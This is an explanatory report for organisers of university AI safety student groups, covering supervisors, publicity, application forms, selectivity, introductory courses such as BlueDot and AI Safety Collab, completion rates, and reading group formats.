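Where no frontier lab is nearby, the easiest substitute is a thesis. Most master's students have to write one, the university provides a supervisor, and the work counts towards a degree. The group's job is to find supervisors willing to take on an AI safety topic. On AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub*, students can ask to join an existing research group or bring a project, and the organisers handle coordination for anyone who offers to supervise.

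Supervisors seem to be scarcer than students who want supervision. In spring 2026, AI Safety Amsterdam used its front page to ask researchers to supervise "top-tier students", and in June its hub listed one supervisor, Leon Eshuijs, who works on mechanistic interpretability. A student who wanted to write about AI policy or testing models for dangerous abilities would have needed to look elsewhere. The group is at a large university with a strong AI department, so a group in a smaller city can expect to have more trouble finding supervisors at first.

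The organisers who compared notes in 2024 were very confident that most large groups do too little to reach faculty. Besides supervising, a sympathetic professor can help a group recruit. At the University of Buenos Aires, far from any lab's headquarters, a professor emailed students on behalf of a group's founders, vouched for the founders and came to most of their sessions. Lecturers in Amsterdam were also willing to help, but the founders there were doctoral students, and a bachelor's student may get fewer replies.

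Doctoral students are harder to attract, especially for a group that has none yet. The 2024 organisers suggested offering them a role such as leading a reading group or research team, or inviting them to talk about their own work. This should suit the Netherlands, where doctoral students are usually university employees and many already help supervise theses. These roles take a few hours and use skills they already have, and younger members gain someone to consult between events.

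The same organisers broadly agreed on sending members to outside programmes for research mentoring, and named SPAR, MARS and MATS, which all pair participants with experienced AI safety researchers. SPAR is part-time and remote, so a student in Gothenburg can take part as easily as one in Berkeley. MATS is full-time and based mainly in Berkeley and London, so it better suits someone who has finished a degree or can take time off. Using outside programmes lets organisers spend their own time on things that have to happen locally, such as weekly discussions and dinners. However, the programmes choose their participants, so a group can't promise anyone a place.

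London is the nearest large concentration of lab researchers. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would make the city its largest research hub outside the United States, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI had around 30 researchers there at the time, while Google DeepMind employed around 2,000 people in the UK across all roles, not only safety. Students from Amsterdam can reach London by direct train, but moving there to work is harder because EU citizens need a visa. British ministers had promised to fast-track AI specialists and refund their visa fees. Berkeley is farther away, so a trip there makes most sense for a workshop or a programme that covers travel.

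Policy is the one area where continental students have a geographical advantage. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, is in Brussels, two or three hours by train from most Dutch universities. Many of the people who write, interpret and apply those rules trained in law or political science, so a group that wants to offer careers close to home has good reason to recruit in those faculties too, as the Groningen group has.

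### Publicity

Organisers in the 2024 exchange were very confident that mass email was an effective way to advertise where the university allows it. The founders in Buenos Aires also rated mailing lists highly, though their friendly professor probably helped, since students are more likely to open a message from someone who teaches them. They had only moderate success with presenting a safety paper at an existing AI paper club and with handing out flyers in AI-related classes, which carried a code that opened the group's Telegram channel. They wished they had written an information page with answers to common questions much earlier. Students who scan a flyer will want to know what the course is, how long it lasts and whether it requires programming.

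Proposing a safety paper to the campus AI club takes almost no effort. Larger talks take more work, and poll results on them were mixed. Voters agreed unanimously that a talk or panel with a high-quality guest improves a group's standing on campus, and by 6.5 to 1 that it motivates existing members, but they split 6 to 4 on whether it helps recruit for a course at the start of the semester. These votes suggest that a panel with a professor is better for winning over other professors than for filling a course. The Zurich organisers used their introductory evening to advertise their course, but they haven't published how many of the people listed went on to apply.

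Few campus groups report buying advertising. BlueDot Impact advertised an online alignment course that ran from June to October 2024, and compared the cost of each click, application and accepted applicant on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit, the workplace forum Blind and the programmers' site DEV Community. Its staff later judged the wording fairly weak. For the next course, their adverts described the course's benefits and credibility instead of making general statements about AI. They also tried Facebook and Instagram, because adverts there had worked well for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and for AI Safety Hungary. The Hungarian group is the closest precedent for a continental student group, but BlueDot gives no figures for that group's adverts and had not yet analysed its own results. BlueDot can also accept people from almost anywhere, whereas a campus group wastes money on clicks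 from outside its city.

Organisers have to decide how openly to describe the risks. Voters backed explicitly mentioning existential or catastrophic risk in advertising by 9 to 0.5, one of the poll's clearest results, and noted that there are many ways to phrase it. AI Safety Amsterdam says it works to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence". The Delft organisers wrote of "societal-scale risks" and explained that their course was not mainly about present-day applications such as self-driving cars. But voters rejected, by 8 to 3.5, a claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy". Because the claim combines honesty with gloom, they were probably objecting to frightening people rather than to being open.

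The Buenos Aires founders instead presented their sessions at first as an exploration of AI's risks and its effects on society, and left the heavier topics to the readings. One regular, a physics professor, came to learn about reducing bias in her research and found that the subject was much larger than she had expected. That approach may reach people who would be put off by a poster about catastrophe, but the course then has to explain catastrophic risk to them. BlueDot found that even on a course about AI alignment, participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. Some students may also feel misled if they sign up to discuss biased algorithms and end up reading about human extinction. A plain sentence about catastrophic risk on the poster avoids both problems with little downside.

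News events can also draw people in, as researchers' public warnings did with the Amsterdam founders. The widely reported AI security incidents of summer 2026 may have had a similar effect just before the autumn courses opened. No group appears to have published application numbers for that autumn alongside those of earlier years, so there is no evidence either way. Organisers could check by comparing their application numbers across years and asking applicants when they first became interested, because someone prompted by the news may still say they heard about the course from a friend.

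### The Delft application form

Delft AI Safety Initiative's *AI Safety Fundamentals* is the application form for a five-week autumn course. The form doesn't state a year, but its deadline of Tuesday 10 September fits 2024. The organisers explain why they want contact details, machine learning experience and availability. The other entries in the table are inferences from the form's questions.

| What applicants provide | What it tells the organisers |
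|---|---|
| Which group they are applying to | Where to send the application, which suggests that several groups shared the form |
| Contact details | Where to send calendar invitations, and whom to add to the WhatsApp group |
| A rating of their own motivation | Little, since anyone can choose a high rating |
| Career stage | Whether they are a bachelor's student, a doctoral student or a professional |
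| Machine learning experience, on a scale from none to a published paper | Which applicants to put in the same discussion group |
| Where they heard about the course | Which publicity worked |
| Their reasons for joining, in 30 to 150 words | Whether they have a reason, and will spend a few minutes explaining it |
| A five-minute answer to a question about AI safety | Whether they have read the group's website, and how they reason |
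| Earlier contact with AI safety (optional) | Whether the course would be too basic |
| Weekly availability | Whether they can attend a cohort at a fixed time |
| Anything else that strengthens the application (optional) | Strengths that the other questions missed |

Only a few of the application questions can justify a rejection. The organisers say they use the question about machine learning only to match people of similar experience, and that the course requires no programming. Availability can rule someone out, since each cohort meets at the same time every week. The organisers screen applicants mainly on their two written answers.

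Applicants can choose to use their five-minute answer to respond to the proposal "if it causes harm, just turn it off". This suits beginners because it needs no technical knowledge, and the obvious response, to agree, is a poor one. A thoughtful applicant might ask who would notice the harm in time, or whether a company would switch off a system that its customers depend on. The organisers ask applicants to look at a description of the problems on their website first, so a careless answer also suggests that they didn't read it.

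The whole form probably takes about 15 minutes. The 2024 organisers were confident that an application should take at least that long, even if the group intends to accept nearly everyone, because the effort deters people who would drop out later. The written answers are probably a weaker filter now than in 2024, because a chatbot can write both fluently in a few seconds, whether or not the applicant cares about the subject. A ten-minute conversation would be harder to fake, and a group with twenty applicants could talk to all of them in an afternoon or two.

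### How selective to be

Voters in the poll favoured, by 9 to 2, accepting fewer than half of the applicants to introductory courses. The Harvard group has accepted around half of its applicants and still has about fifty participants, because more than a hundred people apply each semester. The 2024 organisers said their advice only works for groups with a large enough pool of applicants, and they recommended a minimum standard rather than a fixed acceptance rate.

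With few applicants, a low acceptance rate can leave a course with too few participants. Delft's discussion groups had four to seven people. If fourteen students apply and the organisers accept everyone, they can run two groups of seven. If they accept fewer than half, they have one group of at most six, and two dropouts would reduce it to the minimum of four. During its 2024 course, BlueDot had to break up cohorts that became too small and move the participants to others, but a student group with a single cohort can't do this. Rejecting applicants also means losing possible future facilitators.

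A better test is whether the group has more suitable applicants than places. The number of places depends on the number of facilitators, so a group with three facilitators and Delft's maximum of seven per cohort can take 21 people. If fifteen apply, rejecting a suitable applicant just leaves another seat empty. The organisers should still turn away someone who can't make the weekly meeting or has left the written answers blank. The poll's advice to be selective clearly makes sense only if, say, forty people apply for the 21 places. The 2024 organisers also acknowledged that exclusivity may do more harm on some campuses than on others. Students used to open university clubs may resent being rejected from a reading course.

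By 9 to 3, voters in the poll rejected the claim that groups should select for talent over motivation when they have to choose, for example by turning down a highly motivated applicant to a technical course who has no background in computer science. The Delft organisers also favour motivation. The Harvard group expects participants in its technical course to know the basic concepts of machine learning, which is reasonable for a course that often uses research papers. A group that can't turn people away can do what Delft did and put beginners together, so that they don't spend the session listening to doctoral students discuss training methods.

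A small group can also postpone the choice. Every voter in the poll favoured selective membership with members-only events, and the organisers generally saw completing an introductory course as a good minimum requirement. An application to the course may include only 150 words about the student's motivation, but after five weeks the facilitator will know whether the student did the reading and listened to the others, and can use that to decide whom to invite to a retreat or research project.

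## Running an introductory course

Almost every university group runs an introductory course, and organising it takes most of the group's time during the semester, according to *Your group needs all the help it can get*, an essay for organisers. Some groups avoid the work by sending people to BlueDot Impact's online courses. Others share it by joining AI Safety Collab, a common course for many local groups and a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). The rest find readings, rooms and facilitators on their own.

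### The argument over BlueDot

New organisers are often told to "just send people to BlueDot", including by some funders. In 2025 an organiser who had worked at AI Safety Hungary published an objection to this advice, pointing out that BlueDot turned many people away. In March 2025 it accepted 28% of applicants to its twelve-week alignment course and 47% of applicants to its twelve-week governance course. It also ran each course only about once every three months, so a student who missed a deadline could wait until the next semester. A BlueDot staff member told him that they had rejected people they were excited about, often because of poor applications, and had accepted some applicants only on the third or fourth try.

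These rates are 18 months old and BlueDot has since changed its courses, so a student's odds today may be better or worse. The rates were averages over all applicants, and in 2025 BlueDot was most interested in experienced professionals from outside the field, so a bachelor's student in Aachen probably had a lower chance than the averages suggest. This preference also weakens the claim that local courses duplicate BlueDot's work, since student groups mostly teach students.

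Students who take a local course also meet people they can talk to afterwards, whereas those who take one online may never meet the rest of their cohort. Someone who takes a course in Delft already knows the people who will run the next hackathon, and may lead a cohort the following year. Readers of the Hungarian organiser's essay added that some students dislike online courses, and that a class at a university can make the subject more respectable there.

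Organisers learn from the work too. BlueDot grew out of an effective altruism group in Cambridge, and a group at the École normale supérieure in Paris led to the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which publishes a textbook that many groups now teach from. These are the successes people remember, though, and nobody has counted the organisers who went on to unrelated jobs.

The main objections to local courses concern quality and scale. BlueDot had about 2,500 participants in 2024 and a team of only six in 2025, while a student group may spend a semester teaching a dozen people. One researcher argued in reply to the essay that technical AI safety is not a local problem, so newcomers should take the best course available and local groups should mainly offer company. They also doubted that a rougher course would win more trust. The Hungarian organiser answered that students forgive a lot in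 a course that a friend recommends. He conceded that most people should still go to BlueDot unless a local group can serve them adequately, and that inexperienced student organisers shouldn't make someone over thirty the only professional in a cohort.

BlueDot's staff did not defend the slogan. One of them agreed with much of the essay, thought it a mistake to avoid work because another organisation is already doing it, and said that a competitor would push BlueDot to improve.

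Nobody has compared people who took a local course with similar people who took BlueDot's, so claims that one is better rest on reputation. A new group's choice will often depend on whether it has facilitators. If two members have already taken a course and are willing to lead a cohort, the group can teach its own. If nobody has, the organisers could take BlueDot's course and start teaching a semester later.

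### Choosing a curriculum

Few groups write a curriculum from scratch. BlueDot Impact publishes its reading lists along with exercises, sample answers and documents for running the discussions. Its *Running versions of our courses 2026* (2026) lets anyone use and adapt these materials without asking, provided they credit BlueDot and market the course so that nobody mistakes it for BlueDot's own.

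A group in Delft could advertise its own AI safety course as "based on" BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, but not as "the BlueDot AGI Strategy course". It couldn't claim to run the course in collaboration with BlueDot unless BlueDot had agreed. Students could receive certificates for completing the Delft group's course, but not for completing BlueDot's. AI Safety Amsterdam followed this practice by crediting BlueDot in its spring 2026 announcement. BlueDot doesn't own many of the articles on its reading lists, so a group that wants to translate them into Danish or German may have to ask their authors for permission.

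For a time, groups could also apply to host an official BlueDot cohort. According to *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026), posted on 14 February, BlueDot would pay a local facilitator its normal rate and give participants its certificate, career support and access to its Slack workspace. The facilitator had to have worked for BlueDot before or know the field well. Participants had to pass BlueDot's usual selection, and the cohort would not go ahead if too few people from the area did. BlueDot has since removed this option from its page. It now invites groups with especially promising participants to apply for a grant towards a venue, snacks or a stipend, which could be a second source of money for student groups, though a much narrower one than Pathfinder.

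BlueDot Impact's current courses cover AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Some of them suit students less well than the old AI Safety Fundamentals did. *AI Governance* takes just under 30 hours and is for policy professionals moving into AI and technologists moving into policy. BlueDot presents *Technical AI Safety* as a route to research fellowships, technical policy jobs or a new project. BlueDot chose the AGI Strategy course for its sample student society advert, and that course is probably the safest starting point for a mixed group of beginners.

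The main alternative is the AI Safety Atlas, CeSIA's open textbook. According to its team's account on Manifund, a fundraising site, the Atlas was written with semester-long courses in mind. The introductory and governance chapters are for a general audience, and the core is for students who want more technical depth. A textbook suits a beginner who would get lost among blog posts and papers by a dozen authors. But it can fall behind the field between revisions, and the Atlas team expected to rewrite some sections.

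| | BlueDot Impact | AI Safety Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Reading lists, exercises, discussion documents | One textbook, with guides for facilitators |
| Scope | Separate courses on strategy, technical work, governance and biosecurity | Technical work and governance in one book |
| Certificate | The group's own, which may credit BlueDot's curriculum | CeSIA and the Atlas offer to put their names on it |
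| Help for local groups | Templates, facilitator training materials, free software, occasional grants | Help with designing a custom curriculum |
| Groups that have used it | Amsterdam (2026) | Gothenburg, Budapest, AI Safety Collab |

The Gothenburg students tried out early chapters of the AI Safety Atlas before the book had that name. The Atlas's *AI Safety Courses* lists a twelve-week course in Gothenburg and a later eight-week one. Other users include a master's programme in Paris, which fitted the material into seven two-hour sessions and a project.

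The Groningen group, AISIG, taught AI Safety Fundamentals to more than 40 students in two years, from bachelor's to doctoral level. It then announced in its *Courses* that it would switch to *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a course by the Center for AI Safety in the United States. The organisers wanted a broader syllabus that also covered malicious use, accidents during development and people's growing dependence on AI.

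Organisers disagree about how much to change a borrowed curriculum. In the 2024 poll, 6.5 votes were against changing BlueDot's curriculum much and 6 were for allowing it. A group teaching for the first time has little reason to change anything, because it won't know which sessions go badly or which readings people don't finish until it has taught the course for a semester.

### Sharing the work through AI Safety Collab

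AI Safety Collab began as a way for groups to pool facilitators and paperwork. Courses in Germany ran under its name from winter 2023. AI Safety Gothenburg advertised a governance course and an alignment course as part of a joint round with over 20 groups worldwide. The dates it gave fit spring 2024.

According to AI Safety Collab, local organisers in the spring round of 2025 copied an application form from a template, advertised the course in their city and were expected to answer messages on Slack. They supplied facilitators if they could, and after the course they spoke one-to-one with each of the more engaged participants. Amplify, a marketing organisation, offered to run online adverts for free if the group paid for the advertising space.

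By the following winter the centre had taken over the applications too. ENAIS, Lili and Dennis (2025), in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, divided the work like this:

| Central team | Local group |
|---|---|
| Receives and handles all applications | Shares the application form in its city |
| Schedules the cohorts and provides the online workspace | Suggests or invites facilitators |
| Trains facilitators and supplies publicity templates | Holds meetups in person, if it wants to |
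| Answers questions on Slack | Keeps in touch with keen participants afterwards |

ENAIS estimated that a local organiser would need 2 to 10 hours a week until applications closed on 14 January, and at most 3 hours a week after that. It posted the call on 19 December, so most of the recruiting fell in the Christmas holidays. When a reader asked whether facilitators would be paid, ENAIS answered that it couldn't afford to pay them.

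Adam Jones, then on BlueDot's staff, doubted that an outside coordinator saves much work. BlueDot had tried this with a few groups and found that it could create more work than it removed, especially for a small course. Groups asked for their own facilitators, in-person meetings, or different or translated readings, and the central team had to track every exception. When a facilitator fell ill, one more person needed to know. Jones thought that most of these requests were unnecessary and that organisers would do better to get more things roughly right. He thought a student group could manage with a Google Doc and a few online forms.

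The Hungarian organiser replied that AI Safety Collab had made the arrangement work by offering much the same course to everyone, and that a group that couldn't run a course alone would accept a standard one. The numbers partly support him. By early 2025, volunteers had taken about 400 people through the programme, paying only for a Zoom subscription. The project's page for the Better Futures Fellowship now lists 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over eleven rounds of various AI safety courses.

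However, standard courses are mostly online. Eight of the nine German cohorts in the summer of 2024 met online. A student who joined through the local group in Aachen could easily have ended up on a weekly video call with people from other cities, without the local contact that is one of the best reasons not to use BlueDot. In-person meetups can restore some of that contact, but ENAIS made them optional and left them to the local groups.

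### From eight weeks to four

Both rounds in 2025 consisted of eight weeks of discussion followed by an optional four-week project. Participants on the technical track read the AI Safety Atlas, and those on the governance track used BlueDot's material. The winter round of 2026, from 26 January to 1 March, had an orientation week and then four weeks of discussion, all on the Atlas, with no project.

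ENAIS did not explain the change. Organisers in the 2024 exchange had leaned, without much confidence, towards a course of about seven weeks for most groups. Those who preferred three to five weeks argued that a shorter course wastes less effort on people who will drop out anyway and lets groups offer something further to those who stay. Voters agreed, by 5 to 2, that newcomers should start with something shorter than a full introductory course. In four weeks, though, a cohort has time for little more than the main arguments about risk and one or two possible answers.

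It is unclear whether AI Safety Collab still teaches beginners. In June 2026, *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course* (Lili, Kambar and Dennis, 2026) announced the Better Futures Fellowship, a nine-week programme run on the same infrastructure. It covers how to make the long-term future go well if humanity survives, and is for people who already know the ideas of effective altruism or AI safety. A month later, *Applications Open* (ENAIS, 2026) stated that the programme was "not an introductory AI-safety course". It runs from 31 August to 1 November, when many student groups hold their introductory courses, and is the only programme on AI Safety Collab's page.

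ENAIS hasn't announced the end of the introductory course, and it calls the fellowship a pilot, so it may run the course again. The AI Safety Atlas page still lists AI Safety Collab's course as active, but it describes the eight-week format of 2025 and is probably out of date. A group that was counting on the shared course for spring 2027 should ask ENAIS before advertising it.

### One week in a cohort

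The Delft AI Safety Initiative taught its autumn course on campus in weeks three to seven of the university's first quarter. This gave the organisers two weeks of term to recruit and avoided the exams at the end of the quarter. Each week participants read for two hours on their own and then met for an hour and a half in cohorts of four to seven. The course took about 17 hours in total.

The five weekly topics were:

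1. the present and future of AI;
2. the risks of artificial general intelligence;
3. goal misgeneralisation;
4. scalable oversight and model evaluations;
5. interpretability and governance.

The third week, for example, covers goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended. A delivery robot trained in a building where the post room is always at the end of the corridor may learn to go to the ends of corridors, and nobody will notice until it works in a different building. Participants would first read about the problem at home. A facilitator could then ask one of them to explain it without jargon, and ask the others how a developer might discover the mistake before selling the robot.

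Facilitators who understand the material may still struggle to fill ninety minutes, and prepared discussion documents help. In the Better Futures Fellowship, as Lili and colleagues describe it, participants paste a short written exercise into a shared document before the session, and the facilitator works through timed activities that use what they wrote. This is meant to keep the facilitator's workload light and make sessions consistent. BlueDot's documents are free to use and save volunteers from planning each session alone.

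The Delft course is short compared with those of other groups. AISIG's *Applications for our Technical and Governance AI Safety courses have opened* advertised a Groningen course of eight weeks at about four hours a week, or 32 hours in total. BlueDot's governance course alone is nearly as long, so a group that kept to Delft's weekly hours would need more than eight weeks to teach it. The Delft organisers evidently chose to cover less. For instance, they taught governance and interpretability together in the last of the five sessions.

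AI Safety Amsterdam instead kept its technical and governance courses separate in spring 2026. People could register as participants or facilitators until 22 February. Separate courses let a law student skip the material on neural networks, but the group needs facilitators and enough applicants for both. In the German round of summer 2024, which drew on the whole country, 32 people finished the alignment course and only 6 finished the governance course. A governance cohort in a single city can easily end up with two members, so a small group would do better to teach one mixed course.

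### Reading in the session or at home

Most groups, like Delft, set the reading as homework. But experienced organisers in the 2024 poll agreed, by 9 to 2, that participants should read during the session, and none felt the point needed discussion. They argued that many participants don't read properly at home, whereas people who have just read a text remember it and can assume that everyone else in the room has read it too. They also recommended handing out printed copies so that nobody gets distracted by email.

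The vote is interesting because many groups, perhaps most, weren't doing this at the time, but it reflects the opinions of only eleven people. MAIA at MIT, for example, currently runs an eight-week reading group with no work outside the weekly meetings.

If the Delft cohorts had done all their reading in the room, each meeting would have lasted three and a half hours. German participants who answered a survey reported preparing for about 135 minutes a week in winter 2023 and 145 in summer 2024, and those who answered were probably among the more diligent. A group that wants to fit the reading into a two-hour session has to cut it to perhaps 40 minutes by choosing the most important text and listing the rest as optional. If most people only skim two hours of reading, they may learn more from 40 minutes of careful reading.

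Technical texts are harder to read during a session, because a doctoral student in machine learning may finish a paper while a law student is still on the second page. Reading aloud in pairs, or giving the fast readers a harder question, helps a little. Online groups don't have printed copies and can't easily tell whether anyone is reading.

The founders in Buenos Aires found that most of their participants read at home, but hardly anyone did the exercises. They began to split each session at the start, so that those who had done the material went straight to open questions while the others got a short summary. This spares prepared participants the recap, but in a cohort of five it may leave someone with nobody to talk to.

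### How many people finish

AIS Collab Germany counted applicants, attendance and completions for its winter 2023 and summer 2024 courses. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Finished | 30 | 38 |
| Attended at least once, as a share of applicants | 53% | 72% |
| Finished, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
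| Finished, as a share of those who attended at least once | 48% | 63% |

The completion rate depends as much on the denominator as on the year. In summer 2024, 38 people finished the course, which was 46% of the 83 applicants but nearly two thirds of those who came to a session. The organisers accepted all but one applicant, so the rate among accepted people was also 46%.

AI Safety Collab advertised a completion rate of 63% "in recent cohorts" while planning its 2025 courses, and repeated the figure when recruiting groups for the spring and summer rounds, without saying what it was a percentage of. The figure matches the German course of summer 2024, which 38 of 60 participants completed (63.3%), so it probably comes from that course and leaves out applicants who never attended. Another round may have produced the same percentage by chance. If the figure does come from the German course,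 the adverts used the better of the two German rounds and the base that gave the higher rate.

The advertised satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 is harder to trace. In winter 2023, German participants rated the feeling of community 8.9, but their likelihood of recommending the course only 7.8. The recommendation score was 7 the following summer. For winter 2026, ENAIS and its co-authors quoted a lower completion rate (54%) and a higher satisfaction score (9.5). They didn't give the base for these figures either, so the lower completion rate may reflect a more honest count, a harder year or a larger programme with less committed participants.

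### Where people drop out

In Germany, more applicants dropped out before the first session than at any later point. Of the 88 who didn't finish in winter 2023, 55 never attended. In summer 2024, 23 of the 45 who didn't finish never attended, including one person the organisers turned down. Many of them had probably applied quickly and found by the first session that they had exams, a job or less interest than they thought. It is also easy for people to stay away from an online course, because the other participants haven't met them.

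Attendance fell among those who did come. In the winter course, it dropped from about 90% in the first week to about 40% in the eighth. In the summer course, it dropped from 78% to 38% around the sixth or seventh week, then recovered to 48% at the end. These percentages must refer to people who came at least once, since 78% of everyone accepted would have been 64 people, and only 60 ever attended. By the last week of the winter course, then, about 25 people were spread over 12 to 14 groups. It is hard to keep a discussion going with two participants and a volunteer facilitator, and this may have led some of the remaining participants to leave too.

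The summer course put nearly the same number of people into nine larger groups, and a higher share of participants finished. That fits the idea that larger groups cope better with absences. But only two rounds are available for comparison, and the applicants and the balance of topics also differed. The figures are also weak evidence about courses on a campus, where participants may know one another from lectures and can stay for dinner.

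In both rounds, more people "finished" than attended in the last week, so a participant could evidently miss the final session and still count as finishing. The organisers don't say what they required. Elsewhere the rules are often stricter. The AI Safety Atlas page lists common conditions for a certificate as attendance at 80% of sessions, reading and active participation, and a final project or equivalent. Fewer than five of the German participants handed in a project in winter 2023, and two did in summer 2024. With a compulsory project, the completion rate for that summer would have been about 3%, unless the requirement had led more people to do one.

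### What organisers changed

The German organisers recommended compulsory exercises, a final quiz or exam, compulsory projects with a small prize, and stricter conditions for certificates. They also wanted to state the weekly workload clearly, hold a meeting for facilitators halfway through, and collect everyone's availability before forming groups. The Delft organisers already asked for availability on their application form.

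Later rounds of AI Safety Collab followed only part of this advice. The project stayed optional in 2025 and then disappeared. The German organisers had suggested using established material such as BlueDot's until the new textbook, the Atlas, was ready. The technical track was using the Atlas by spring 2025, so the coordinators presumably considered it ready. ENAIS also offered facilitator training and central scheduling, and it shortened the course. This reduces dropout in a different way from making the course more demanding, because a four-week course ends before the weeks when German attendance was lowest. Its completion rate could therefore rise even if participants were no more committed than before.

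The share of accepted applicants who never attend may have fallen slightly, but the published comparison doesn't establish this. In spring 2025, when the programme had become international, the organisers accepted 312 of 372 applicants. AIS Collab Germany counts 236 of those accepted (76%) as active and presents this as an improvement on 73% in summer 2024. But the 2025 figure counts people assigned to a group, while the 2024 figure counts people who attended at least one session. Some of those assigned will never have attended, so the comparable figure for 2025 is probably below 76%.

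An orientation week, as in the winter 2026 round, is an easy way to avoid undersized cohorts if organisers form the cohorts afterwards. At the German rates, a group that accepts 20 people can expect 11 to 14 to come at least once and 5 to 9 to finish. If organisers fix four cohorts of five in advance, each may have only two or three people by the second week. If they instead hold one opening meeting and then divide up those who came, they can start two full cohorts and have two spare facilitators to cover illness.

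## Running a reading group

Unlike a course, a reading group discusses one paper per meeting, is usually open to anyone, and has no set end date. Organisers don't always make this distinction. In spring 2026, the *AI Safety Fellowship* at EPFL was advertised as a "technical reading group", but it was a course of four Thursday sessions on the AI Safety Atlas, and organisers asked people to sign up for at least three.

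A reading group is much less work than a course, because the organiser needs a paper, a room and someone who has read the paper. It also gives people who have finished the introductory course a reason to keep coming. But the organiser can't know who will come or how much they will understand. That problem led organisers in Cambridge, England, to develop the curriculum behind many of today's courses.

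### How Cambridge came to develop a curriculum

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group that met to talk about a paper or blog post. Because people interested in the subject had no alternative, and it was unclear whether they needed to know any machine learning, participants had very different backgrounds and unpredictable gaps in their knowledge. Keen newcomers came and didn't return. The best-informed members learned little, and how much they got out of a meeting depended on who else came.

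In November 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put together a structured reading list after talking with an organiser from Cambridge's effective altruism group. From January to March 2021, ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it out in two cohorts of five, so that they could teach it themselves later. Ngo led one cohort and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, led the other. Ngo then revised the list, and the Cambridge organisers opened a second round that summer. They expected about 50 applications, received more than 250, and accepted 168 people. The curriculum became AGI Safety Fundamentals, which BlueDot Impact later ran and student groups adapted.

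This is the Cambridge organiser's own account. He gave no attendance figures for the old group and only presumed that newcomers left because they felt out of their depth. He thought lockdowns might explain some of the demand for the course. He judged the discussion group by whether it led people into AI safety careers, but a few researchers who only wanted a good conversation might have been happy with it.

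Zurich AI Safety advises people to take an introductory course before joining its reading group. Anyone unsure whether they need one can check whether the topics in an AI alignment course syllabus are familiar. The course is optional, and the organisers are relaxed about homework too. For the session on scheming models, they recommended reading at least some of the paper but didn't require it. This combination is sensible because a presenter has time to summarise a paper in ten minutes but not to teach machine learning.

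### Five groups compared

The Zurich group's calendar alternated paper sessions with AI Futures evenings in the months before its July 2026 retreat. One paper session in May lasted an hour. For a meeting on Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities, the organisers suggested four sections to read and promised a summary for anyone who hadn't read them. The event page lists 16 people. The group also held a *Paper Discussion Group* on whether to pause frontier AI development, with 17 people listed. The host, a member of the group, opened with the basic case for a pause and let people choose one of five texts. The organisers listed no prerequisites, and someone who had never trained a model could have followed the argument.

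Safe AI Lausanne's reading group met every other Wednesday from 18 March 2026, for an hour and a half in an EPFL classroom. It was open to everyone from beginners to experienced people, though the organisers said some background in modern AI would help. Its page lists 7 people. The page for the EPFL fellowship, which began on 19 March at the same hour, lists 16. The fellowship offered free dinner and on-site reading, and required some machine learning but no knowledge of AI safety. Any of these could explain the difference in numbers, as could the promise of a complete course in four weeks.

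The mAI alignment lab's group at the University of Bonn discusses recent papers on alignment and related topics. Its session on 12 May 2026 lasted an hour and took place in a university room and on Zoom. People could join a mailing list to hear about later meetings.

BLISS Berlin's *Bliss Reading Group* covers machine learning generally, not just AI safety. Its past series, each led by one or two named people, have covered audio models, optimisers and machine learning in healthcare. Craig Dickson led a series on technical alignment that ended on 9 February 2026, and two other people hosted a season of three alignment papers that spring. Each series met weekly on Mondays, and BLISS scheduled one meeting for 75 minutes. The spring season's first session lists 18 people and its second lists 23. An AI safety group could therefore offer to lead a series at an established machine learning club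 instead of finding its own audience.

At the University of Southern Denmark, the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab scheduled ten meetings between 3 February and 27 April 2026. Eight people presented the nine scheduled papers, so almost nobody had to prepare more than once. A student group with three organisers would find it harder to share the work this widely unless it also asked regular attendees to present.

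| Group | Frequency and length | People listed | Who picks the paper | Who hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Regular, about 1 hour | 12 to 23 | Organisers announce it | City and university group, sometimes with a co-author |
| Lausanne | Every other week, 90 minutes | 7 | Organisers announce it | Student group |
| Bonn | Recurring, 1 hour | Not published | Organisers announce it | University research lab |
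| Berlin | Weekly during a series, 75 minutes | 18 and 23 | Probably the series leader | Machine learning group |
| Southern Denmark | Most weeks | Not published | Probably the presenter | University research lab |

The headcounts are probably registrations, and they come from only a few sessions. They vary enough within Zurich alone that a group shouldn't conclude much from a single evening.

### Choosing a format

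The most useful guide to formats is *How to run a high-energy reading group*, by an organiser of biosecurity meetups in California. It opens by describing a bad meeting in which six people sit around a table, two have skimmed the text, two haven't opened it, and someone asks what surprised everyone. It recommends four formats that avoid this: pairs, a role for everyone, a single presenter, and reading together.

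Pairs work because both people have to take part. Assigned roles work for up to about six people. One person summarises the reading, another brings questions, a third picks out passages, and so on. Ninell, who ran a reading group in Berkeley in the summer of 2022, found that roles got people to read and talk, but she thought the role of connecting the text to one's own life added little and would have preferred more people bringing questions. Roles rarely suit an open group because organisers need to know who is coming to assign them. The guide suggests a presenter for groups of up to about 15.

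Reading beforehand allows a longer text and leaves the whole meeting for discussion. It works when people feel some obligation to one another, which strangers at an open event don't. A commenter on the guide pointed out that groups go wrong when organisers do nothing to make people read, then run the discussion as if everyone had. Reading in the room avoids that, but a full research paper is too long. An effective altruism group and a research lab at the University of California, Los Angeles solved this in 2025 by having each week's moderator write a two- to three-page summary, which everyone read and annotated in silence for 15 to 20 minutes. *Streamlining academic reading groups*, their account of the format, notes that the silence was a little awkward at first but became one of the best parts of the meeting. It suggests drafting the summary with ChatGPT, provided that the moderator reads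 the paper and corrects the draft. This check matters because a mistake in the summary would mislead everyone who relied on it.

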